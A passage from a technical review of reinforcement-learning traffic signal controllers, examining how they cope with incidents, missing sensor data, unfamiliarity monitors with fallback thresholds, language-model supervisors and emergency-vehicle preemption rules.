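where I is the average travel time in the conditions used for training and I′ is the average in the conditions used for testing. IDQN on the grid averaged 146.08 seconds while training without incidents and 234.57 when the researchers tested it with them and allowed no further learning. The PDI is therefore (234.57 − 146.08) / 146.08, or 0.61.

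A blocked street delays traffic under any controller, so part of that loss has nothing to do with learning. Under max-pressure control, which is not trained, travel time in the same test rose by 20%, from 161 to 194 seconds. MPLight's PDI on the grid was also 0.20, so its performance fell about as much as that of max-pressure control, the rule it imitates. The worst result was FMA2C's PDI of 1.95 in the Cologne region. Its travel time nearly tripled there, from 99 to 292 seconds, while travel time under max-pressure control rose by about a third.

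Other metrics measure the learning process itself, which matters if a city lets a controller keep learning on live streets. The Learning Stability Index is the average squared change in travel time from one episode to the next. For IDQN on the grid, it rose from 7.3 without incidents to 815 with them, or from typical jumps of about 3 seconds to about 29. Some of this rise is unavoidable because an hour with a long closure may follow an hour with a short one. Incidents also raised total travel time over the whole of training, by 11% for FMA2C on the grid, 24% for IDQN and 86% for IPPO. FMA2C had the smallest increase of the three, but its travel times were already longer than under fixed-time control before any incident.

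In the transfer test, each controller first learned without incidents, then continued to learn with two per episode. On the grid, IDQN's average travel time jumped from about 150 to nearly 400 seconds, while MPLight's rose by about 60 seconds and FMA2C's by about 25. IDQN gradually recovered, though its results stayed erratic, and the other two got worse as training went on. IDQN's nearly 400 seconds is well above the 235 it averaged in the test without further learning, possibly in part because a controller that is still learning tries some phases at random.

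In the Ingolstadt region, FMA2C did much better. It kept improving after the incidents began and settled at about 303 seconds, ahead of the greedy rule's 334. But that training lasted 1,400 episodes, each with an hour of disrupted traffic. A real district with one such hour a week would take 27 years to provide the same amount of experience.

### Whether it helps to train on incidents

In T-REX, training controllers with incidents often made them perform worse when new incidents occurred. In the Ingolstadt region, IDQN averaged 453 seconds under new incidents if it had trained with incidents, and 285 if it had not. For MPLight in the Cologne region, the figures were 224 and 129. Rodrigues and Azevedo had reported encouraging results with this kind of training in 2019, but at a much smaller scale.

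Nguyen and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, so more or better data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the traffic itself, such as when the next car arrives, and remains however much data is collected. In their account, incident training leaves a lot of epistemic uncertainty because incidents differ in place, severity and timing. The controller then overfits, learning responses that suit the blockages in its training but fail on others. This is plausible on a rough count, since a hundred training episodes contain 200 blockages, and only about ten of those would be on the approaches to any one junction on the grid.

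Across three methods and five networks, controllers trained without incidents did better under new incidents in 8 of 15 cases. This supports a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that such controllers generalise better overall. Many of the differences are also tiny compared with the spread between test runs. For example, on the grid, IDQN averaged 235 seconds without incident training and 239 with it, both with standard deviations of more than 80. The effect also varied by method, as incident training hurt MPLight in four of the five networks and helped FMA2C in four.

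An overfitted controller should do well in training and poorly on new incidents. IDQN fits this pattern in the Cologne corridor, with 135 seconds in training and 260 in the test. On the grid it took 224 seconds in training and 239 in the test, so it already performed poorly on the incidents it trained on. One possible reason is that its data do not distinguish a queue behind a crash from a queue at a red light, so it has to learn a compromise between the two. The選 selection method may also matter, because the researchers tested the version of each controller with the best ten consecutive training episodes, and a mediocre controller can get a good average if the blockages in those episodes happen to be minor.

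Incident training can also worsen a controller's performance when there are no incidents. On the grid without incidents, IDQN's time was 152 seconds after normal training and 254 seconds after incident training.

The same four researchers repeated the comparison in *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026), training five RL methods with and without incidents on the grid and the Ingolstadt region. The table shows travel times in seconds for the three methods that both studies tested this way. The first figure in each cell is for training without incidents, and the second is for training with them. Only the two figures within a cell are comparable, because the later study counts travel time from each car's scheduled departure and lets the simulator clear vehicles that have been stuck for five minutes.

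| Network and method | 2025 study: without / with | 2026 study: without / with |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, IDQN | 235 / 239 | 204 / 397 |
| Grid, MPLight | 192 / 179 | 173 / 169 |
| Grid, FMA2C | 269 / 252 | 222 / 231 |
| Ingolstadt region, IDQN | 285 / 453 | 451 / 315 |
| Ingolstadt region, MPLight | 515 / 556 | 336 / 366 |
| Ingolstadt region, FMA2C | 366 / 334 | 348 / 318 |

Two of the six results reverse. The most striking is IDQN in the Ingolstadt region, where incident training added 168 seconds in the first study and saved 136 in the second. The later study trained only one controller per method and condition, so chance in a single training run could determine whether incident training appeared to help or hurt. In that study, IDQN and IPPO also got worse during incident training on the grid, which looks more like a failure to learn than overfitting. Incident training therefore does not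 always backfire. Whether it helps seems to depend on the method, the network and perhaps the training run, and nobody can yet predict the result.

### Failures that severity does not predict

The 2026 study also ran every controller through the same traffic with and without incidents, so the difference between the two runs is the delay the incidents caused. This comparison avoids the main weakness of the PDI. The next table gives average travel times on the grid for three of the scenarios. For each RL method, the researchers report the form of training that did better in their tests. CoSLight is an RL method that learns which junctions should coordinate, and GNN-MPC is the researchers' new controller.

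| Controller | No incident | Two streets fully closed, for 5 and 10 minutes | One lane blocked on each of two streets, for 7 and 29 minutes | One street closed for the last 41 minutes, another partly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 290 | 295 | 292 | 349 |
| Max-pressure | 161 | 170 | 163 | 282 |
| IDQN | 147 | 156 | 220 | 573 |
| MPLight | 160 | 166 | 162 | 233 |
| IPPO | 157 | 168 | 168 | 341 |
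| FMA2C | 213 | 220 | 215 | 277 |
| CoSLight | 190 | 195 | 191 | 265 |
| GNN-MPC | 139 | 143 | 140 | 208 |

IDQN was the best of the five RL methods without incidents, and two short full closures slowed its traffic by only 9 seconds. Blocking a single lane on each of two streets slowed it by 73 seconds but barely affected the other controllers. The long closure slowed it by 426 seconds, leaving IDQN far behind fixed-time control, which had been twice as slow without incidents. Even the resulting figure of 573 seconds is probably too low, because the simulator relieves congestion the controller has caused when it moves vehicles out of jams or collisions. It moved an average of 117 vehicles per run under IDQN, against 7 under MPLight.

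This makes such a controller hard to judge in advance. An engineer who had tested IDQN with the two full closures would have had good reason to expect it to handle a blocked lane.

Traffic under fixed-time control slowed the least during the long closure, by 59 seconds, because the signal timings do not respond to misleading queues. But the controller gave each phase 30 seconds in turn, with no tuning to the demand, and traffic was so slow even before the closure that five of the other seven controllers still beat it comfortably during the closure.

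### Better sensors or better learning

Unlike the RL methods, GNN-MPC chooses phases by using a trained neural network to predict how each choice will change the queues. Every ten seconds, the software tests sequences of phases on this prediction, looking 20 seconds ahead on the grid and 60 in Ingolstadt. It adjusts one junction's sequence at a time while holding the others fixed, and keeps a change only if it lowers the predicted total for the whole network. It then applies the first phase of each sequence and starts again with fresh data.

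In five Ingolstadt scenarios, each with two incidents, GNN-MPC averaged 233 seconds, compared with 308 for IDQN, 310 for max-pressure control and 333 for the untuned fixed-time plan. GNN-MPC's lead may partly reflect extra detector data rather than learned prediction. Nearly all the lanes at the stop lines in this network are short turning lanes, and the standard measurements don't extend back past the start of these lanes. GNN-MPC also received counts of stationary cars further back, where around 60% of the total queue stood.

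When Nguyen and colleagues gave max-pressure control the extra counts, its average fell from 310 to 268 seconds, closing more than half of the gap to GNN-MPC. Without the counts, GNN-MPC's average rose to 306 seconds. In this network, better detectors helped even a simple rule, while learned prediction gave almost no benefit without them.

Cars that never enter the simulated area also affect how researchers should score a controller. Standard max-pressure control left 193 of 4,240 cars waiting outside for the whole run, and GNN-MPC left 12. An average that covers only the cars inside would make a controller that keeps traffic out look faster than it is.

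GNN-MPC also has weaknesses. Its one-step-ahead queue predictions for lanes affected by an incident were about nine times less accurate than assuming that nothing would change. On the grid, it sometimes took nearly 15 seconds to make a decision that was due every 10 seconds, a delay the simulation does not account for. It also received the location and extent of each incident as soon as it began, which no city can count on. Withholding this information made little difference, adding about 2 seconds on the grid and having no clear effect in Ingolstadt.

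### Tests with other kinds of disruption

Results are more favourable to learned controllers when demand changes but the streets stay open. One example is Kwesiga and colleagues' controller, which trained on varied trip patterns. *Capacity Region Evaluation for Traffic Signal Control* (2026), a two-page conference paper, compares controllers by their capacity region, the range of demand they can serve without queues growing indefinitely. Its RL controller had a larger capacity region than traditional methods did.

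How far demand has shifted is itself measurable. Taschin and Tonguz (2025), in *Quantifying Distribution Shift in Traffic Signal Control with Histogram-Based GEH Distance*, describe each traffic scenario by a histogram of its demand and compare histograms with the GEH statistic, which traffic engineers normally use to check a model against counts:

GEH = √(2(a − b)² / (a + b))

where a and b are two hourly flows. An extra 100 cars an hour gives 8.2 on a street that normally carries 100, and only 3.1 on one that carries 1,000. In 20 simulated scenarios, a larger distance from the original conditions went with longer travel times, and the link was especially strong for a learned controller. The measure covers demand alone. If a crash closes a street and the same people still set out on the same trips, the distance stays at zero.

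Researchers can also train a controller for recovery from the start. *Traffic Signal Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning Toward Enhanced Resilience* describes one that accounts for how travellers adapt within a day and from one day to the next. Accounting for day-to-day adaptation seems more useful for a week-long bridge closure than for a half-hour crash. An AlphaGalileo press release, *AI-enabled traffic signals help urban road networks recover faster from disruption*, reports that a controller trained to minimise the accumulated consequences of disruption kept them 45% to 59% lower than three conventional methods did. The release notes that this evidence comes from simulation, and calls for calibration with local incident data and validation under real disturbances before the controller is used on the street.

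### From simulation to the street

No published study appears to compare how a learned controller handled an actual crash on real streets with what another controller would have done. Such a comparison would take a long time to produce, because serious incidents are rare at any one junction and no two are alike. Researchers now study the gap between simulation and practice directly, and it has a dedicated benchmark, *Sim2Signal* (2026). Nguyen and colleagues judge that current reinforcement learning methods are not yet ready for reliable use on real roads.

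T-REX also covers only a small part of what can go wrong in a city, since every disruption in it is a blocked lane. The detectors and signals never fail or lose power, and no ambulance needs to get through. Neither study includes an evacuation, which would change demand far more than two blockages do. Marches are also missing, and T-REX's stopped vehicles are a poor substitute for them because vehicle detectors don't register a crowd on foot.

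## Making controllers tolerate or recognise unfamiliar conditions

Engineers can prepare a learned controller for abrupt events by making it more tolerant, so that it still works reasonably well when the streets or the data change. They can also add a monitor that recognises unfamiliar conditions and hands over to a simpler controller. A tolerant controller needs no alarm, but it usually handles only the kinds of disruption its designers thought of. Adding a monitor can cover more kinds, though someone has to decide how unusual conditions must be before it hands over control. Nearly all the evidence for both methods comes from simulation.

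### Training on the disruption

The most direct remedy is to train the controller on disruptions. Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, tried this at a single simulated junction with four approaches, using demand recorded at a real junction on a weekday morning. Every ten seconds, the controller chose one of four phases based on the longest queue in each phase and the time since that phase last had green. Each training episode lasted four hours, with a disruption for about two hours in the middle.

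The table gives average travel times in seconds. The RL figures are for controllers that trained on the scenario in question.

| Scenario | Fixed-time | Actuated | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary morning | 341 | 300 | 202 |
| Before an event: traffic towards the venue doubles | 380 | 304 | 238 |
| After an event: traffic from the venue rises 2.5 times | 414 | 319 | 306 |
| Road closed: no cars arrive from the east | 311 | 227 | 197 |
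| Leftmost lanes from the east blocked for 50 metres | 402 | 324 | 258 |

The RL controller was the fastest in every row, although its lead over actuated control shrank to 13 seconds after an event. Prior training made a large difference. When a controller trained only on ordinary mornings faced blocked lanes, travel times almost tripled in the worst cases. However, such a controller could adapt to after-event traffic within a couple of further episodes, so engineers do not have to retrain from scratch for each scenario.

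These results are weaker evidence of tolerance than they seem. The RL figures come from the last episodes of training, and every episode put the disruption on the same approach at the same time, so the researchers tested the controller on the same event they had trained it on. They also simulated the closed road by removing its cars, which is why that row has shorter travel times than an ordinary morning under all three controllers. On a real street, many of those drivers would use another approach. When the same two researchers and their colleagues later placed incidents at random across whole networks in T-REX, training on incidents helped in only about half of the cases.

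Training on disruptions suits events that recur, such as a stadium emptying onto the same roads every other Saturday, but it is much less convincing for one-off events such as a burst water main.

### Working with missing data

Rodrigues and Azevedo also made detectors fail at random and report a queue of zero. In one test, a working detector had a 1% chance of failing at each step and a failed one had a 5% chance of recovering, so about one in six was not working at any time. They trained some of their controllers with dropout, which switches off random parts of the neural network during training so that it cannot depend too heavily on any one input. Average travel time was 222 seconds with dropout and 315 without it. Actuated control averaged 300 seconds with all detectors working, so the learned controller lost its advantage over actuated control when it was trained without dropout.

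Travel times were longer when failures removed all the data for a phase. With the same share of detectors out but each failure lasting ten times as long, travel times were 281 seconds with dropout and 437 without. When individual lanes failed instead, they were 233 and 259 seconds. Using the longest queue in each phase helps with single-lane failures, because a dead detector in one lane changes nothing if another lane has the longer queue. The time since the last green comes from the signals, so it stays correct when detectors fail and makes the controller less likely to leave an approach waiting too long.

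Tests on a single junction give an optimistic picture, though. Shi, Devailly and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the generalizability and robustness of large-scale traffic signal control*, found that sensor failures hurt a learned controller more in a network of 30 junctions than in one of 3. Their controller, RGLight, represents the streets as a graph with nodes for signals, lanes, the permitted movements between lanes, and individual vehicles. A graph neural network updates each node with information from its neighbours, and two or three rounds of updates are enough to cover a junction and the lanes leading into and out of it. Nodes of the same type share learned parameters, so a controller trained on small artificial networks can run in a city it was not trained on. Every second, each signal either keeps its current phase or moves to the next.

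RGLight is an ensemble of two such networks. One estimates the average future reward of each action, and the other estimates the whole distribution of possible rewards. The software converts each network's values *Q* into shares that add up to 1, then mixes them:

share(a) = e^(Q(a)/5) / Σ e^(Q(b)/5)

score(a) = 0.6 · share₁(a) + 0.4 · share₂(a)

Suppose the first network values keeping the phase at −20 and switching at −22, which gives shares of 0.60 and 0.40. The second network values them at −30 and −24, which gives shares of 0.23 and 0.77. The mixed scores are 0.45 for keeping and 0.55 for switching. The signal changes even though the second network has less weight, because its two values are further apart.

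The mixture can correct opposite faults. In one test on a small grid, the first network alone changed each signal about every 9 seconds on average and caused gridlock, while the second alone changed it about every 33 seconds and held up traffic on busy streets. Together they changed it about every 17 seconds and performed best.

Shi and colleagues trained their controllers with complete data and tested them on street networks from Manhattan and Luxembourg. The next table shows travel times with 20%, 40% and 60% of the vehicle data missing. The times are scaled totals, so they are useful only for comparison with each other. GNN-TSC and IGRL are earlier graph-based controllers, and RGLight builds on IGRL.

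| Controller | Manhattan | Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time, which needs no data | 1,872 | 621 |
| GNN-TSC | 973 / 1,273 / 1,347 | 534 / 651 / 722 |
| IGRL | 967 / 1,164 / 1,260 | 527 / 592 / 683 |
| RGLight | 954 / 1,033 / 1,089 | 468 / 536 / 573 |

RGLight's performance fell the least as data went missing, and it was the only learned controller that still beat fixed-time control in Luxembourg with 60% of the data missing. It also coped comparatively well when demand doubled on an invented network, with a total of 5,030 against 6,051 for IGRL and 13,902 for fixed-time control.

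But the only data that go missing in this study are vehicles' speeds and exact positions. The controller always receives each vehicle's lane, which Shi and colleagues justify by assuming a roadside camera or detector that is unlikely to fail. They do not test a power cut that takes out the cameras.

Other researchers use diffusion models, neural networks that learn to generate plausible data from random noise. *DiffLight* (2024) reports acceptable performance with 70% of the data missing at random. At 90%, its score (lower is better) worsened from 326 to 878 on one dataset and from 343 to 430 on another. The score also depends on where the gaps are. With a quarter of the junctions sending no data, it was 302 when none of those junctions were adjacent and 344 when one was surrounded by others. Blackouts are more like the second case. *RobustLight* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a diffusion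 model to existing controllers as a plug-in, to protect them against both missing data and deliberate attacks on their data.

Any such reconstruction is limited by the traffic in its training data. If that traffic was ordinary, the software is likely to fill the gap with ordinary traffic, which may be badly wrong for a district that people are evacuating.

### Switching to a simpler policy

When observations become poor enough, it is better to stop relying on them. Jiang and colleagues (2024) built BlindLight, which, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, switches between a standard RL controller and a cyclic fallback policy depending on the quality of the observations. In cyclic control, the phases follow a fixed order and the controller decides only how long each one lasts. *GuideLight* (2024) describes this as the usual practice on real streets, where traffic flow is the only thing most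 cities can measure reliably. Many RL controllers also use queue lengths, waiting times and vehicle positions as inputs, so in such a city they would lack some of their inputs even on ordinary days.

A switching rule of this kind needs a measure of data quality and a limit. For example, an engineer might calculate every minute the share of expected readings that are missing or fail a plausibility check. Control would pass to the cyclic policy when this share stays above 45% for two minutes, and return when it stays below 30% for ten. The gap between the two limits stops the signals from switching back and forth between policies when the share hovers around 45%.

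The Luxembourg results give an idea of how much missing data should trigger a switch to fixed-time control. IGRL beat fixed-time control with 40% of the data missing and lost to it with 60%. Linear interpolation between those results puts the crossing point at about 46%, while for GNN-TSC it is about 35%. In Manhattan, both controllers still performed much better than fixed-time control with 60% missing, so a limit suited to Luxembourg would switch them off too early. Engineers would have to find the limit separately for each network and controller, and again whenever they retime the fixed-time plan.

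The rule also works only for faults that show up as bad data. When marchers fill a street and its detectors count no cars, the detectors are working correctly and their readings arrive on time, so the rule does not apply.

### Telling the controller what has happened

Someone who knows about a closure could report it to the control software. None of the RL controllers in T-REX received such reports, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that training on incidents does not improve results without explicit information about the incident. The report could add inputs for each lane, such as the share of its capacity that remains and the time since the blockage began. A controller could then learn to treat a queue behind a crash differently from a queue at a red light.

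The extra inputs have to vary during training, because a neural network corrects each weight in proportion to the input attached to it. If the "lane blocked" input is always 0 during training, its weights stay at their random starting values, and the first real closure has an arbitrary effect on the signals.

A hard rule outside the neural network is more predictable and needs no training. Engineers can stop the controller from choosing any phase that leads only into a closed road, or set the saturation flow of a blocked movement to zero, as in the earlier example of the march.

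There is still little evidence that explicit information helps. GNN-MPC, the predictive controller in the previous section, received the location and extent of each incident, but withholding them made little difference. Perhaps its queue data already contained most of the useful information.

The message can also be wrong. In the hypothetical city with 500 sensors, only 11% of alarms were true, so software that changed the signals in response to every alarm would close eight open lanes for every blocked one. Under a hard rule, a false report could hold an open approach at red until somebody noticed. Requiring confirmation of each report, giving it an expiry time and guaranteeing a minimum green for any approach with waiting cars would limit the damage.

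### Measuring unfamiliarity

A monitor can also check for unfamiliar conditions without knowing their cause. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies corrupted observations, actions that are not carried out correctly, and surroundings that respond differently to the same action. At a junction, these could be a dead detector, a signal that fails to change, and a blocked lane.

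Software can measure how unfamiliar conditions are by their distance from the training data. The simplest method subtracts each input's average in that data and divides by its standard deviation. If a queue averages 15 cars with a standard deviation of 5, a queue of 40 is five standard deviations out. Checking inputs one at a time misses unusual combinations. Long queues are common, and so are empty roads beyond the junction, but the two rarely persist together through several greens. A better measure also accounts for how the inputs normally vary together.

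The other common measure is disagreement between several models that engineers train on the same data from different random starting points. The models learn to make similar predictions for conditions that appear often in the data. Training does not constrain their predictions to match for conditions missing from the data, so a wide spread suggests that the conditions are unfamiliar.

The spread alone has no fixed meaning, since 5 seconds might be normal at one junction and alarming at another. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024), a robotics paper, notes that the usual measures of disagreement in ensembles do not correspond to any stated probability. It uses conformal prediction to set the threshold for flagging unfamiliar conditions from a record of disagreement in ordinary ones. In the paper's test, the robot's software flagged a pedestrian's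 deliberately difficult behaviour as unfamiliar, then switched to a controller that avoids everywhere the pedestrian could reach. Traffic signals have no fallback with such a strong guarantee, because a simpler plan can keep conflicting greens apart but cannot guarantee short queues.

### A threshold in numbers

Here is an invented example. Five models predict the average delay per vehicle, in seconds, that would follow if the north approach got the next green. On an ordinary afternoon they predict 38, 40, 41, 42 and 44. The average is 41, and the spread is

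s = √(Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / 5) = √(20 / 5) = 2 seconds

where dᵢ is each prediction and d̄ is their average. Then a lorry breaks down across part of the junction. The models now predict 32, 44, 50, 56 and 68, and the spread is √(720 / 5), or 12 seconds.

To find the normal range, engineers record the spread at 999 ordinary decisions. The 990th smallest value is 4 seconds. By conformal prediction, the spread at a new ordinary decision has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 4 seconds, provided that the decision comes from the same conditions as those recorded. The lorry's 12-second spread is well above this limit, so control passes to the fallback for ten minutes.

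The controller makes a decision every ten seconds, so even a 1% error rate causes frequent false alarms. If errors are independent, a false alarm occurs on average after about 17 minutes of normal running. The junction then spends ten minutes in fallback before the monitor starts again, which adds up to nine hours of fallback a day.

The table compares three thresholds over a year. It assumes that each hour of needless fallback delays 1,500 vehicles by 12 seconds each, a total of 5 vehicle-hours. It also assumes 20 hours of serious disruption, during which the learned controller would cause 100 vehicle-hours more delay per hour than the fallback.

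| Threshold | Ordinary decisions above it | Needless fallback | Disruption missed | Total cost in vehicle-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 1 in 100 | 3,285 hours | 1 hour | 16,525 |
| 8 seconds | 1 in 10,000 | 52 hours | 4 hours | 660 |
| 16 seconds | 1 in 1,000,000 | Half an hour | 16 hours | 1,603 |

At the lowest threshold, the city runs the fallback for more than a third of the year despite paying for a learned controller. At the highest, drivers hardly notice the monitor on ordinary days, but it misses most disruptions, including the lorry. The middle threshold loses the fewest vehicle-hours here. The lowest would be worthwhile only if catching each of its three extra hours of disruption saved about 5,400 vehicle-hours. The vehicle-hour total also leaves out the ambulance stuck in the queue, which may be the best reason to choose a lower threshold than the one with the lowest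 total.

Calibrating a threshold to keep false alarms rare also takes a long record. A threshold that only one in 10,000 ordinary decisions exceeds requires at least 9,999 recorded decisions, or about 28 hours of data. A one-in-a-million threshold requires nearly four months of data, and ordinary traffic may have changed by then.

The same trade-off appears in electricity networks, where *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) tests a controller that switches from an RL policy to a conventional optimiser when the models are too uncertain. At a strict setting, the optimiser took over in 75.8% of test episodes, and the fallback removed 94.0% of the extra cost from broken operating limits in critical states. At a looser setting, the optimiser took over in 61.5% of episodes, and the fallback still removed 88.0%. Both settings gave good protection but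 left the RL policy in control for well under half of the episodes. If a city got similar figures on ordinary days, it might reasonably question whether the RL controller was worth buying.

The normal range can also drift. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* notes that a learned model's errors typically grow later in a sequence of actions, so a detector can raise an alarm because of this trend even when the anomaly has had no effect. At a junction, the evening peak could likewise trigger an alarm every day if long queues are harder to predict than short ones. Separate ranges for different hours would help, but each would be based on fewer records.

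### How a controller can be confident and wrong

Disagreement between models does not always warn of unfamiliar conditions, as the march shows. Detectors on the north approach register 40 waiting cars and an empty road beyond, as they would at any junction just before a light turns green. Five models trained on ordinary traffic would all expect the queue to clear, and might predict delays of 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21 seconds. The standard deviation of these predictions is about 0.6 seconds, far below any threshold in the table, even though the march is preventing every car from moving.

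The models agree because they share the same training data and detectors. Disagreement between them can reveal a gap in the training data, but it is little help in detecting a false reading that looks familiar, and it cannot reveal a wrong objective. For example, if five models all count an ambulance as one ordinary vehicle, they can all make it wait.

Scores that look like probabilities can also mislead. RGLight converts values of −20 and −31 into shares of 90% and 10%. It converts −200 and −211 into the same shares, even though both choices are very bad. The 90% measures how far one option is ahead of the other, so an operator who read it as a 90% chance of being right would be mistaken.

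Comparing predictions with what happens next is a better test for the march. If the models predicted that 20 cars would leave during a 40-second green and the stop-line detector counted none, something is wrong with the street or the sensor. One such green might mean a stalled car at the front, but two in a row would justify a fallback and a call to the control room. The drawback is that this test detects the problem only after the software has given one or two greens to traffic heading towards the crowd.

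### Language models above the controller

Language models can take in information that a signal controller's usual inputs don't include, such as a police message that a march will cross a bridge at three o'clock. In *Virtual Traffic Police*, Wei and Yang (2026) put a language model above an ordinary controller. The table gives some of their results with max-pressure control as the ordinary controller. The first two columns of figures show ambulance delays in seconds, in very heavy and moderate traffic respectively. The last column shows a percentage score (higher is better) for a scenario where elderly people need to cross in very heavy traffic.

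| Version | Ambulance, very heavy traffic | Ambulance, moderate traffic | Elderly crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pressure control alone | 97.6 | 9.1 | 29.7% |
| Without step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 | 65.1 | 12.5 | 4.1% |
| Without step-by-step reasoning, ChatGPT-4o | 71.5 | 11.1 | 16.2% |
| Full system, first encounter, DeepSeek-V3 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 84.5% |
| Full system, first encounter, ChatGPT-4o | 71.0 | 8.7 | 98.0% |
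| Full system, second encounter, DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 1.7 | 98.7% |
| Full system, second encounter, ChatGPT-4o | 6.3 | 4.1 | 98.7% |

In its best result, the full system almost eliminated the ambulance's delay. But the simpler version did worse than having no language model in four of its six results. It lengthened the ambulance's delay in moderate traffic and made it harder for people to cross.

The first encounter is the fairer test for a rare event, and its results depended heavily on the choice of model. In very heavy traffic, the ambulance lost 5 seconds with one model and 71 with the other, although the second model did better for the crossing. By the second encounter, the system had already dealt with the same incident once, so those rows are better evidence of its ability to learn from experience than of how it handles unfamiliar events. Both language models date from 2024, and newer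 ones may well do better, but that would have to be tested on first encounters with many different events.

Placing the language model above the controller also relaxes the time limit. A controller that picks a phase every ten seconds cannot wait half a minute for an answer, but it can keep running while the language model works out a change to its settings. That delay matters little during an hour-long closure, but an ambulance at 50 km/h travels more than 400 metres in half a minute and may have passed the junction before the change takes effect.

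A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, could in principle solve the problem of the march, because camera images would show people on a road that the vehicle detectors register as empty. Glare and smoke would still obscure the images, and the model can misread a clear picture too. Like the ensemble, it can be wrong with high confidence, and it may give a persuasive explanation for its mistake. Engineers can limit the harm by letting the model change only a few settings within fixed bounds, and by making each change expire unless somebody renews it. The roadside cabinet would still block conflicting green signals, but it would not stop the model from closing the wrong street.

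## Clearing the way for emergency vehicles

Preemption lets an ambulance on a call request a green light from the signals ahead, so the signal software does not have to infer an emergency from traffic data. Most preemption follows fixed rules and involves no learning. Clearing the way in time is difficult because, before the ambulance arrives, pedestrians have to finish crossing its path, other traffic has to stop, and the cars queuing in front of it have to leave.

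### From request to recovery

A typical preemption has six steps:

1. A transmitter in the vehicle, or a computer in the dispatch centre, sends a request to the junction. Newer systems include the vehicle's position, speed and direction.
2. The roadside equipment checks that the vehicle is authorised. A fixed identity number offers only weak protection, since somebody could record it and send it again. A digital signature that includes the time is much harder to reuse.
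3. The controller ends any conflicting phase, with the pedestrian clearance (the time for people to finish crossing), then the yellow and the all-red interval. If the ambulance's approach is already green, it stays green.
4. The controller holds the green while the queue drains and the ambulance passes. At some junctions a special lamp confirms to the crew that the request has worked.
5. It releases the green when the vehicle has passed, when the request stops, or when a time limit runs out.
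6. The junction goes back to its normal plan. It is now out of step with its neighbours, and the controller has to lengthen or shorten phases over several cycles until the offset is right again.

Buses usually get a milder treatment called priority, in which the controller extends a green light or starts it early but otherwise keeps its normal sequence.

### Five ways to send a request

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
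|---|---|---|
| Infrared or strobe light | An emitter on the vehicle flashes at a set rate towards a receiver on the signal | A lorry, a bend, heavy rain or direct sun can block it |
| Siren detection | A microphone at the junction picks out the sound of a siren | Echoes off buildings can trigger a green for the wrong approach |
| Short-range radio | The vehicle transmits a message that passes around obstacles | Other devices can interfere, and signal strength gives only a rough distance |
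| Satellite position | The vehicle calculates its position and sends it by radio or mobile network | Tall buildings can block the satellites |
| Dispatch system | Staff or software request greens from a fire station or control room | The request is wrong if the driver takes another route |

Position data allows the most precise control, because the junction can calculate when the vehicle will arrive and detect when it has left. But if the data is sent over a mobile network, the junction can take ten seconds or more to release the signal after the vehicle has gone, and the network may be overloaded in a disaster, when the city needs preemption most.

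### What American rules allow engineers to cut

In the United States, the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD) sets the rules. According to the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), the current version is the 11th edition with Revision 1, dated December 2025. The technical corrections in FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition, Revision 1 Supplemental Summary of Changes* do not change the preemption rules. States can add their own provisions, as California's transport department, Caltrans, has done in its *California MUTCD 2026 Edition*.

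The table sets out the federal rules on timing, with the rules on bus priority for comparison.

| Part of the sequence | Going into preemption | During preemption and coming out | Bus priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Full length | Full length | Full length |
| All-red after yellow | Full length, unless the signal returns to the green it was just ending | Full length | Full length |
| Pedestrian walk signal | Engineers may shorten or skip it | No exemption | Normal minimum, with narrow exceptions |
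| Pedestrian clearance | Engineers may shorten or skip it | No exemption | Full length |
| Yellow straight back to green | Allowed | Banned | Banned |

The rules protect drivers more than pedestrians. The yellow light is kept in every emergency because a driver close to the junction cannot stop instantly. A pedestrian can in principle hurry, wait on an island or notice the siren, but that assumption is less reliable for someone who is deaf or walks slowly.

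Guidance published by Wisconsin's transport department (WisDOT) recommends a pedestrian clearance long enough for a person walking at 3.5 feet (about 1.07 metres) per second to cross, which means 15 seconds for a road 16 metres wide. If preemption cuts this to 5 seconds, somebody who stepped off the kerb just before the clearance began will walk about 5 metres during it and another 5 metres during a five-second yellow and all-red. They will still be more than 5 metres from the far kerb when the waiting cars get their green. The countdown display should go dark as soon as preemption starts, since its number would be wrong.

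Preemption can also mislead drivers. TxDOT's *Yellow Trap*, from a Texas manual on signals near railways, describes a danger that can arise when the controller ends the green in one direction but holds it in the other. A driver waiting to turn left across the oncoming traffic sees a yellow, assumes that the oncoming drivers see one too, and turns in front of them. If one of the oncoming vehicles is an ambulance, a collision could be worse than the delay that preemption was meant to avoid. Keeping both directions green removes the misleading yellow.

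### How far away the request has to start

The distance at which the controller must receive the request is

D = v · (p + c + q)

where v is the vehicle's speed, p is the pedestrian clearance, c is the yellow plus the all-red, and q is the time the queue needs to drain. If the first driver takes two seconds to react and one car then leaves every two seconds, a queue of ten cars needs 22 seconds. With 15 seconds for pedestrians and 5 for the yellow and all-red, the total is 42 seconds. An ambulance at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres a second, so the request has to arrive when it is about 580 metres away.

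Abu Dhabi's system has a shorter range. Khaleej Times' *Green lights for ambulances, AI to predict crashes* (2026) reports that emergency vehicles there can trigger a green from up to 400 metres away, a distance an ambulance covers in 29 seconds at 50 km/h. In the example, clearing the crossing and stopping the other traffic takes the first 20 seconds, and only about three of the ten queued cars can leave in the remaining nine. The ambulance loses about 13 seconds unless drivers pull over. If the controller skips the pedestrian clearance, the time needed falls to 27 seconds, in which the ambulance travels 375 metres, 25 less than the range. A 400-metre range is therefore adequate for this queue only if people on the crossing lose nearly all of their clearance time.

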